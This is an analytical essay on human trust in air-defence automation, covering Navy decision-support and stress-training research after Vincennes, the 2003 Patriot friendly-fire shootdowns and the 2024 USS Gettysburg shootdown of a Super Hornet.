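Sixteen Navy officers looked at printed screen images of eight aircraft, five assumed to be commercial and three assumed to be hostile, all behaving somewhat provocatively. They rated how threatening each aircraft was and had up to 15 seconds to give an order for it. In one condition, the response manager listed the full range of actions for every aircraft. In another, it listed only five mild defensive actions for the assumed commercial aircraft and only the remaining, more aggressive actions for the assumed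 hostile ones. St. John told the officers that the lists were suggestions and that they could order anything, or nothing.

The lists still influenced the officers, who tended to order what was on the list in front of them. Those shown the short list therefore gave milder orders towards the assumed commercial aircraft. The lists made no significant difference for the assumed enemies, although an earlier experiment had found an effect for both kinds of aircraft. They influenced officers who had served as captains or tactical action officers just as much as they influenced the others. The threat ratings did not vary with the lists, so St. John concluded that the panel worked as a memory aid, directing attention to certain actions without changing what officers thought the aircraft was.

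This matters for trust because the list of actions a machine offers can influence an officer who disagrees with its judgement or never considers it. A short list of mild actions could protect an airliner that the software has identified correctly, but if the software has mistaken an attacker for an airliner, the same list leaves out the actions that would save the ship. A third version, which listed every action and marked the recommended ones in colour, produced orders much like those from the full list. The experiment used printed snapshots, which are very different from combat, and did not score whether the orders were right, so it shows that the lists influenced orders but not whether that influence was harmful.

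### Training people for overload

The training group thought that ordinary practice left crews unprepared for overload. *Stress Exposure Training*, by Driskell and Johnston, sets out a three-phase method in the programme's main book, *Making Decisions Under Stress* (edited by Cannon-Bowers and Salas, 1998). Trainees first learn the likely effects of stress, such as a pounding heart and narrowed attention, and how to respond to them. They then learn particular skills, such as prioritising tasks. Finally they practise those skills while the instructor gradually adds noise, time pressure or extra work. Full realism comes late because too much pressure at the start can stop people learning the basic task.

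Driskell and Johnston describe several supporting experiments. People who received information about stress beforehand made fewer errors and felt less anxious in a computer-based decision task. In another experiment, stress made members of three-person teams think more about their own jobs and less about the team's, and teamwork training reduced this effect. The benefits of stress training also carried over to a new source of stress and to a new task. The chapter does not give the size of these effects, so it is hard to say how much a naval crew would gain.

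The traditional military answer is drill. Driskell and Johnston cite a trial in which people who had practised stripping and reassembling a machine gun well beyond basic proficiency made 65% fewer errors eight weeks later than a control group. But heavy repetition can also make people persist with a response after it has stopped being correct. This risk is small when they are reassembling a machine gun, but large when the response is to fire at an aircraft that is not responding.

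The programme also gave conflicting advice on how to think. Driskell and Johnston report that people trained to consider few alternatives and decide quickly did better on a time-pressured task than people trained to analyse systematically. Hutchins and colleagues wanted officers to learn to think critically, by questioning their current assessment and looking for other explanations. Both could be right, since most contacts fit a familiar pattern and a few do not. The difficulty is telling which kind is on the screen. The Vincennes crew thought the airliner they shot down fitted a familiar pattern very well.

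The researchers developed a self-correction method for whole teams called Team Dimensional Training. After an exercise, the team reviews its performance under four headings: information exchange, communication, supporting behaviour, and initiative or leadership. An instructor teaches the team to run this debrief with a written guide. The headings make it harder for a crew to discuss only whether the missile hit, when it may be more useful to ask why nobody passed on the correct height.

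### The final experiment

Johnston, Fiore and colleagues tested the display and the training together in *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (2002). They divided 96 Navy officers into sixteen teams of six. Eight teams received a two-and-a-half-hour critical-thinking course, teamwork training and practice at debriefing themselves. In these teams, the captain and tactical action officer also had the prototype display. The other eight teams had standard displays and training based on the officers' usual course. All the teams then defended a ship in four half-hour Arabian Gulf scenarios.

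A rater who did not know which teams had received the training scored teamwork from transcripts and videotapes. The trained teams did better on all four measures. The published test statistics imply an advantage of about 2.0 standard deviations for information exchange, 1.6 for communication, 1.3 for leadership and 0.9 for supporting behaviour, though the last was not statistically significant. These effects are very large, but they are imprecise because there were only eight teams on each side. The true advantage in information exchange could plausibly be between about 0.8 and 3.2 standard deviations.

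Better teamwork is only worth having if it leads to better defence of the ship. Here Johnston and colleagues used a combined measure, which they called team decision efficiency:

efficiency = (team performance − individual workload) ÷ √2

Both quantities are in standard deviations from the average, so a positive score means a person's team did well relative to the effort that person reported. Captains and tactical action officers averaged 0.20 with the training and display, and −0.32 without them. The other four members of each team scored slightly worse with both (−0.05) than without them (0.08). The average for all six people differs by less than 0.1 between the two conditions.

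Team members share a performance score, so any gap between the two senior officers and their subordinates must come from workload. The senior pair reported roughly half a standard deviation more workload than the others in the control teams, but about a third of a standard deviation less in the trained teams. Only the senior pair had the new display, so it probably made their work easier, although the critical-thinking course may also have helped them more than it helped the others.

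The two groups had nearly equal efficiency for correct actions taken on time. The trained teams' advantage was mainly in correct actions taken late, particularly planning and carrying out a response to a hostile aircraft, and the difference in late actions was significant only in a one-sided test. Johnston and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of more deliberate work. A late warning is better than none, but it may help little against a fast missile.

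The researchers could not assign officers to the two conditions at random, and the trained teams spent longer preparing. The study's design also does not separate the effect of the display from that of the training. The study offers reasonable support for the whole package as a way to improve teamwork, but weaker support for any one part.

### What reached the ships

The prototype seems to have remained a research tool. Schmorrow was still studying its usability in September 1998, ten years after the shootdown (*A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*, 1998). In the final experiment, the prototype ran as a standalone system, synchronised with a simulator. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, drew on studies from 1999 and 2000 to propose guidelines for a threat display in an air-defence support system, so Navy researchers were still working out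 what such a display should contain. Later Aegis displays may have used some of the prototype's ideas, but there is no clear evidence that the Navy installed the prototype itself.

In 1988 Admiral Crowe asked for the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing, level or descending. The second version of the prototype showed this with an arrow beside each track's readings. In 1996, eight years after his request, Morrison and colleagues wrote that the arrow was unique to their prototype and that officers with conventional systems still had to infer the trend themselves.

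The training came closer to regular use. The simulator was already part of officer education, since everyone in the final experiment had spent at least 48 hours on it beforehand. Researchers adapted Team Dimensional Training for instructors aboard ship. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe the TADMUS Integrated Trainer, a self-paced computer course in tactical decisions, developed as the Navy moved more training onto ships because of smaller budgets and crews. It is unclear how many ships used either. A course is much easier to introduce than a new display because nobody has to alter the combat system, but its benefits depend on each new crew taking it and continuing to practise.

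## Patriot batteries and the allied aircraft they shot down, 2003

Patriot is a land-based US Army air-defence missile system whose software does much the same work as that of Aegis. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews launched missiles because of false labels that their software had assigned, whereas the sailors on Vincennes had entered the false label "F-14" themselves.

Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), an independent committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight successfully and the ninth probably successfully. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties,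 more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who later investigated the shootdowns, counts only 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the whole campaign (*Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Two of these, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. This is another effect of the base rate. Two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties is a very low rate, but friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, so the errors were a large share of all engagements.

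### Where the automatic mode came from

Patriot has two modes for engaging targets. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, but an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the software fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the company had adapted the rules for automatic engagement from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected would have been an enemy weapon, and letting one through could have killed millions. Patriot watches much lower airspace, where most of the traffic may be friendly.

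When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Hawley heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the batteries shot none down, and he thinks this made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the automatic mode, but it had no effect. By 2002, automatic engagement was the default, according to an Army manual cited by Kahn and colleagues.

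Hawley accepts automation in principle and agrees that crews facing a large missile attack need it, but he criticizes Patriot's version as nearly all or nothing. Once the automatic mode was on, operators had few ways to influence how the software chose its targets, short of stopping it.

### The Tornado

Just before midnight GMT on 22 March, an RAF Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait while the crew of a Patriot battery watched for ballistic missiles. As the pilot began his descent, the battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. The crew saw a missile symbol coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator.

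The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission.

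Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. But loading the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

The software already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for identifying a hostile missile, so when the crew's challenge got no reply, that gave them little evidence beyond the symbol on their screen.

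Accounts disagree about whether the Patriot batteries were in automatic or semi-automatic mode. Breaking Defense, a news site, says they were in automatic. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. By Hawley's account, the batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were in automatic mode, so what Kahn and colleagues describe could fit only the Tornado. The British summary doesn't name the mode, but it describes a crew that launched the missile and could have delayed firing, which sounds more like semi-automatic. Hawley's history, however, suggests automatic mode, because he says that units later put their launchers on standby so that the software could remain in automatic.

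FlightGlobal added to the confusion by reporting that the battery was in "autonomous mode". The board had used "autonomous" to mean that the battery was operating without its normal links to headquarters, not that it was firing by itself.

Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but criticised the rules for doing too little to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the software had classified as a missile.

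### The F-16 that fired first

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a Central Command statement reported in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board said the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system", so this time the aircraft's side misidentified the target. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, defended the pilot in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. He thought the pilot probably knew that a ground radar was tracking him, but perhaps not that it was a Patriot's.

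It is less clear what the battery was doing. The Los Angeles Times reported that it had locked on in preparation for firing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a weaker source, says that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic, and suggests that the software correctly identified the F-16 as friendly. These reports do not establish whether the F-16's IFF was working or how many seconds the pilot had.

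Pilots had good reason to be nervous about Patriot batteries. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth on aircrews who dropped chaff (material that confuses radar), manoeuvred hard and called radar aircraft to make a Patriot battery drop its radar lock on them. UPI (2003) reported that the Navy pilot Nathan White named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

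### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

A Patriot missile killed White near Karbala on 2 April as he flew his F/A-18 back towards his aircraft carrier. Patriot units had already put their launchers on standby as a precaution after the loss of the Tornado, so that the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

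Hawley explains how the precaution failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, the officer overseeing the engagement, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare the batteries to fire, but they were still in automatic mode, so the software fired from the first launcher that became available. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. As the missile neared where its target should have been, it switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

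Other accounts differ on what the batteries were tracking. Central Command's investigation found that two batteries had misidentified the F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The Defense Science Board also describes the aircraft as misclassified, as did Hawley in 2011. If his later version is right, the software was tracking something that did not exist, and even a working IFF on the F/A-18 would not have cleared the false track. Neither Hawley nor the Board's public summary reports whether White's IFF was working or how long the director had to decide, though ballistic missiles generally leave very little time.

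An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch, when operators can still abort a missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted, as Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*.

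### Why the errors got through

The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Still, the investigations agree on a good deal.

Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. Programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The British board wanted much tighter criteria based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria could miss a weapon that nobody knew Iraq had, but broad ones were also dangerous with thousands of friendly aircraft overhead. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

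The Defense Science Board listed Patriot's displays among the things poorly suited to the war, although its public summary doesn't describe the fault. The Tornado case suggests that the displays presented conclusions without showing how uncertain they were. The crew saw a symbol for a missile, but not the weak match behind it, which was based on criteria they had not written. Hawley describes the software as "brittle", meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and a crew can't allow for ambiguity that the screen leaves out. However, Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air-defence branch, also worried that operators were failing to take in what their screens did show, and a better display would only partly solve that problem.

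Both boards found that batteries were too isolated. The battery that shot down the Tornado was waiting for its communications equipment from the United States, and it reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. More generally, the Defense Science Board found that Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft lacked the links and software to share and match their tracks routinely, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Planners tended to assume that this sharing was already happening.

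The same Board judged that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Coyle said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests had found problems telling friend from foe by the early 1990s. The air route planners also contributed. The Tornado followed the published height and speed for its return, but the British board thought it might have taken a different route if the planners had considered where the Patriots were.

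The British board found that the Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Crews practised recognising generic threats, with little work on the threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The Army's own inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. According to Hawley, the Army had also reduced crew experience and training after 1991, just as it came to rely more on the automatic mode. An operator who only has to notice the rare mistake needs to understand the software better than one who follows its normal procedure, though less training may have seemed reasonable if the machine was doing more of the work.

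### Why a person who confirms each shot may add no check

Requiring a person's approval adds a judgment about the target only if that person knows enough to make one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. An operator who catches nine out of ten of these mistakes reduces the rate of wrong shots to one in 10,000. An operator who follows the same procedure but simply approves the label leaves the rate at one in 1,000.

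Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, reserve the term "positive human control" for firing decisions based on conscious problem solving, as opposed to "uncritical acquiescence" in the system's recommendation. They also point out that designers automate a task because they think the machine will do it better than a person, yet expect a person to overrule the machine when it is wrong.

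The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little evidence on which to overrule the system. They had a symbol, the lack of an IFF reply, which the software had already used, and whatever came over a relayed radio link. They had a minute, the symbol indicated a weapon aimed at them, and they had been trained to trust the system. They had the same evidence whether they approved the shot in semi-automatic mode or let it go ahead in automatic mode, so the disagreement about the mode matters less than it first seems.

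Long quiet periods make it even harder for operators to check the software properly. Vane described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." An operator who has lost track of the surrounding traffic must first work out what is in the sky and then judge whether the software has labelled it correctly. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its mode.

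Human approval can still be useful. The crew would probably have saved the Tornado by waiting, even without identifying it. But waiting is risky if the missile is real, so a crew needs some independent reason to delay, such as a report of a returning aircraft or the knowledge that Iraq was unlikely to have such a weapon.

### An Army that trusts the system and a Navy that trusts people?

Kahn and colleagues compare staffing, manuals and training, and argue that an organisation can build a bias into its crews. They think the Army tends to favour the system and the Navy the human, although Patriot and Aegis have similar settings, from manual identification to automatic fire.

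Kahn and colleagues have fairly strong evidence about the Army. The 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default, and separate inquiries criticised the training. Their evidence about the Navy is weaker. They say that several qualified officers and sailors help to identify a track on an Aegis ship, but they do not give a comparable description of a Patriot crew. For the Navy's doctrine and training, they rely heavily on one source, the 1991 manual that warns of faulty IFF. That manual's rule for silent contacts when time is short would not have saved the Tornado.

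The same manual describes training as a never-ending process that should continue "until actions become almost second nature." Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the Navy places responsibility on its people. The manual's advice also seems similar to the drill that the Army's inquiry criticised.

The two services also had different jobs. In 2003 Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, which leave a team little time to deliberate, so some of the Army's preference for automatic fire came from its mission rather than its culture. A preference for human judgment does not prevent mistakes either. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this in discussing Vincennes, and in 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the Navy's own Super Hornets.

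### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot engagements, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives. Luckily, the batteries faced no more Iraqi missiles. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

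The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to an engagement. It replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby, in which the command that prepared a launcher could also release a missile. This is how the tactical director came to fire unintentionally. Weapon Safe prevents that kind of accidental launch, but it cannot ensure that the operator's consent is well informed. Hawley's team found that design changes like this one increased the need for training.

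The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot, holding exercises with "unbriefed surprises", fixing Mode 4, and giving returning aircraft safe corridors. The head of RAF Strike Command asked for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the British recommendations. With such a warning, the Tornado's crew would have known to use the existing procedures for a failed IFF, which could not help them while they thought it was working.

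Patriot training improved too. It now includes incidents like those of 2003, and trainees learn how to query the system to test its classifications. Hawley thinks perhaps the most important change is the acceptance that the system can be wrong. But he found that training was not substantially longer, and that most of the new material had been added to old courses. His team demonstrated a different approach with soldiers from a working Patriot unit, using expert instructors and repeated practice on particular skills. The results were positive, and units were then able to get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method.

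The Army's personnel system also hindered expertise by moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley cites research suggesting that it takes several years of full-time work just to become competent at a job this complex.

Hawley had been warning about Patriot since 1992, so he may have been inclined to see the reforms as inadequate. But his 2011 article also quotes J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who said a recent trial had shown that Patriot needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script and crews faced a situation they had not trained for.

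## USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group that had been attacking ships in the region for over a year. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed just behind the second jet. Gettysburg belongs to the same class as Vincennes and has a later version of Aegis.

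Fortune (2024) reported the same day that it was unclear how a cruiser could make this mistake when radar and radio link the ships of a battle group. Unlike the airliner that Vincennes shot down, the Super Hornets belonged to Gettysburg's own strike group and carried encrypted IFF and Link 16, either of which should have marked them as friendly on the cruiser's displays.

The Navy published its command investigation on 4 December 2025, together with reports on three other accidents during the same deployment. Air Force Times reports that it runs 152 pages and that the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions, including any punishments. The Navy also removed the names of those responsible. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* calls this report the most heavily redacted of the four. The public can therefore follow the events fairly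 well, but not all of the investigators' reasoning.

### From the strike on Yemen to the missiles

According to the investigation quoted in Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*, the shootdown happened about a week after the strike group entered the Red Sea and immediately after its first strike on Houthi positions. Gettysburg had been away and rejoined the group only on 18 December. The cruiser's crew ran air defence for the whole group and would have to tell returning jets from incoming missiles, but they took no part in planning the strike, including the jets' return. The air and missile defence commander had not fully approved the carrier air wing's air-defence brief for that night, and the brief did not reach every unit.

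The table gives the investigation's sequence of events, as reported by Air Force Times and by TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Gettysburg fired at 2325 GMT on 21 December, which was 0225 on 22 December in Yemen, so both dates appear in accounts of the incident.

| Time (GMT, 21 December) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 1700 | Aircraft launch for the strike on Yemen |
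| About 1800 to just after 2100 | Link 16 is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond earlier than expected; commanders re-task strike jets to defend the group |
| Until shortly before 2325 | Gettysburg reduces its main radar's coverage while its helicopter lands |
| Before 2325 | Two returning Super Hornets carry the label "unknown" instead of "friendly" |
| 2325 to 2326 | Gettysburg fires two missiles |
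| Until almost 2330 | The strike group's watch officer gives no order to stop |

The group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones that night, according to a US official cited in TWZ's article *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. When the Houthis fired back early, commanders diverted jets from the strike to hunt for drones and missiles. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern. He therefore knew that some friendly aircraft were no longer following the plan.

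The helicopter landing created another gap because Gettysburg had to reduce the coverage of its main radar, the SPY-1. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft flying overhead, might have covered the gap, but its own radar was having problems. A ship that loses radar contact with an aircraft has to identify it again when it reappears.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, believes this is how the crew lost the first jet's identity. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he writes that at least one operator had received a valid encrypted reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. When the radar detected the jet again, somebody identified it as a "vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming missile. Eyer relied on unnamed informants and wrote before the Navy had finished its investigation. His account agrees with the official one in several places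 but also goes well beyond it, so his unconfirmed details are best treated as leads.

The jet that Gettysburg destroyed was a tanker that had just refuelled the second jet. The tanker's pilot saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone. When the missile turned towards them, he and his weapon systems officer ejected. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another missile coming at them. They lit their afterburners, put off ejecting for a moment and watched the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea.

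On the carrier, the strike group's lawyer noticed at 2325 that a supposed cruise missile now appeared as a friendly track. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who supervised the fight for the admiral, did not order Gettysburg to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. People aboard the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

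Eyer explains that a strike group works by "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own judgment unless a senior officer forbids it. The automatic mode of Aegis or Patriot is similar, since an engagement continues unless somebody objects in time. Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order from the carrier would probably have come too late for the first jet. It might have helped the second, and was certainly needed for a third Super Hornet, which Gettysburg had targeted but never fired on.

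### What the faults would look like on a console

Investigators found that Gettysburg's Link 16 had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks and had failed repeatedly in the days and hours before the shots. Sailors also described frequent IFF failures of several kinds. Some technical terms are needed to understand them:

- **Mode 5** is the current encrypted military IFF mode, the successor to the Mode 4 that performed so badly in Iraq.
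- **IFF video** is the mark that a display draws where a reply comes from.
- **Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)** is a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks.
- **PPLI**, short for Precise Participant Location and Identification, is the message in which each Link 16 user broadcasts its own position and identity.

The investigators' published list of faults does not describe the screens, so the second and third columns below are inferences from what the equipment is meant to do.

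| Fault | What an operator would probably see | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stale IFF video | An old reply mark that stays on the screen after the aircraft has moved | The mark sits over empty sky, or over another track, while the real aircraft seems silent |
| No Mode 5 video | A radar track with no encrypted reply beside it | A friendly jet looks the same as an enemy missile |
| IFF not matched to CEC | A reply and a shared track, which the software has not joined | The track stays "unknown" although the ship has received a friendly reply |
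| Spiral IFF tracks | Replies plotted along a curling path that no aircraft is flying | A friendly reply seems to belong to nothing, and adds clutter |
| Lost Link 16 positions | No friendly symbol where the aircraft is | The aircraft seems not to belong to the network |

Some of these faults are much easier to notice than others. A track that curls across the screen looks broken, and an attentive operator might realise that a reply mark has stopped moving. But a track without a reply looks normal, because enemy missiles and drones never send one.

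An intermittent failure is harder to notice than a complete breakdown because most friendly aircraft still appear correctly, which encourages the crew to trust the display about the rest. Challenging a friendly aircraft whose position is already known is also a limited test, because a good reply shows only that the equipment worked for that aircraft at that moment, and the next reply may still go missing.

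The Link 16 outage had ended more than two hours before the shots, so it does not by itself explain why the jets lacked a friendly symbol. The network's return may have reassured the crew that the picture was complete. Eyer offers two explanations that are hard to reconcile. He repeats a report that the first jet was not transmitting on Link 16, but he also says that the ship's software was holding up position messages. The investigators listed a "Link 16 PPLI issue" among Gettysburg's own deficiencies, which suggests the fault was on the ship. In either case, an operator would have seen no friendly symbol beside the track.

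According to Eyer, three kinds of message were getting stuck in the Command and Decision system, the part of Aegis that takes in IFF data: Mode 5 replies, Link 16 positions and reports from the electronic warfare operator, who identifies aircraft by their radar signals. He says the operator recognised the Super Hornet and pressed a button to report it, but the report never got through. By his account, the Navy's engineers had known about that problem since 2021, and nobody had told the crew about any of the three faults.

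Navy officials have confirmed part of this. One told reporters that a fault in how IFF worked with other systems affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy was fixing the software. In their published remarks, the officials do not say whether the same program also delayed the positions and the electronic warfare report.

### How a missing reply became evidence of a missile

The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. Sailors on Gettysburg also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, after some radio messages about the returning jets had gone unacknowledged. The crew's reasoning can be reconstructed roughly as follows:

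1. A friendly aircraft answers an IFF challenge, and this contact has not answered.
2. A friendly aircraft appears on Link 16, and this contact does not.
3. All our aircraft are back on the carrier.
4. The Houthis are firing cruise missiles at us tonight.
5. This contact is heading for the carrier, so it is probably a cruise missile.

The first three steps depended on beliefs about the equipment and the aircraft that were false that night, although the conclusion follows reasonably well from the steps and a jet coming in to land does fly low and towards the carrier. Somebody had to check whether the IFF was working, or count the jets that had landed, because thinking harder about the contact would not have exposed the false beliefs.

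The first two steps also look like separate pieces of evidence, and they may not have been. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ship's displays fail to show a friendly jet's encrypted reply 5% of the time and its Link 16 position 5% of the time. If the two failures are unrelated, a friendly jet will lack both

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

of the time, or once in 400. Now suppose that four-fifths of the failures come from one software fault that hides both. A friendly jet then lacks both about 4% of the time, or once in 25. A crew that assumes the failures are unrelated would treat the double silence as sixteen times stronger evidence of an enemy than it really is. If Eyer is right that one program was holding up both kinds of message, Gettysburg's crew faced this problem.

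The crew's orders may have encouraged the same mistake. Eyer says that the group was under "Air Warning Red", meaning that an attack was under way, and that its ships therefore had to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. Under such an order, a silent contact counts as hostile without the crew having to infer it. The order makes sense when few friendly aircraft are nearby. That night, however, the group destroyed four Houthi weapons while, according to The Washington Times (2025), a wave of its own jets was returning from Yemen. A contact approaching the carrier therefore had a fair chance of being friendly, even before anyone checked the IFF.

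Breaking Defense reports that the investigators criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This over-reliance was unusual because the crew trusted the equipment to show them every friendly aircraft, and took a gap in its output as evidence that an aircraft was not friendly. The public accounts do not mention any recommendation to fire. They also leave unclear whether the software or a sailor first labelled the jets "unknown", and which of them changed the label to a missile.

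### Could the automatic IFF challenge have stopped the shots?

According to Eyer, Aegis has a safeguard against this kind of accident. Before any missile launch, the system automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge to the target, and the missile system will not fire if it receives a valid reply.

The challenge could have saved both jets, but only if their replies had reached the software that controls the launch. The safeguard allows a shot unless it receives proof that the target is friendly. It therefore allows a shot at a cruise missile, which sends no reply, and also at a friendly jet whose reply gets stuck inside the ship's computers.

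This is probably what happened. Two jets lost their friendly identity at about the same time, which is more likely to result from one fault on the ship than from two broken transponders. Eyer's claim that the first jet had answered earlier and the Navy's decision to repair ships' software also support this explanation. TWZ writes that a working IFF system would have identified the Super Hornets properly. But the passages of the investigation quoted in the press do not mention the automatic challenge or establish whether either jet replied in the last seconds.

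A stricter safeguard would block every launch unless the ship had recently confirmed that its IFF was working. That would have protected the Super Hornets, but no captain would accept it, because a ship with broken IFF could not defend itself against a real missile. A warning would be more acceptable. The display could mark a silent track differently when the IFF had been dropping replies, or show that a friendly aircraft had disappeared nearby a few minutes earlier. If Eyer is right about the earlier reply, the second warning might have been enough to make somebody hesitate.

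### Seven days out of 45

Gettysburg operated with its strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting, or about 15% of the time. Air Force Times reports that the cruiser and the carrier spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. The two figures are compatible, since the Air Force Times figure seems to cover the whole deployment up to the shooting, while the 15% covers only the last 45 days.

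The joint training had also been short. A strike group official told investigators that a group exercise "longer than two days" would have been preferable, because the crews had to work through a list of tasks without stopping to fix problems. Eyer heard that Gettysburg's performance in training before deployment would once have failed the Navy's standard, but that the Navy certified the ship because it had so few cruisers. The official accounts do not confirm this.

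Practicing together teaches crews more than procedures. A ship alone at sea can't discover that its IFF fails to match replies to tracks shared with other ships, because it has no shared tracks. Its crew also can't learn how this air wing usually looks on the display when it returns, which would help them notice that two of its jets are missing.

The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of integrated training, of cohesion across the group and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up, and insisting, when a colleague seems about to make a mistake. Eyer gives two examples where it was missing. The electronic warfare operator pressed a button when he could have shouted. A woman on the carrier announced over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not often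 or loudly enough to be heard.

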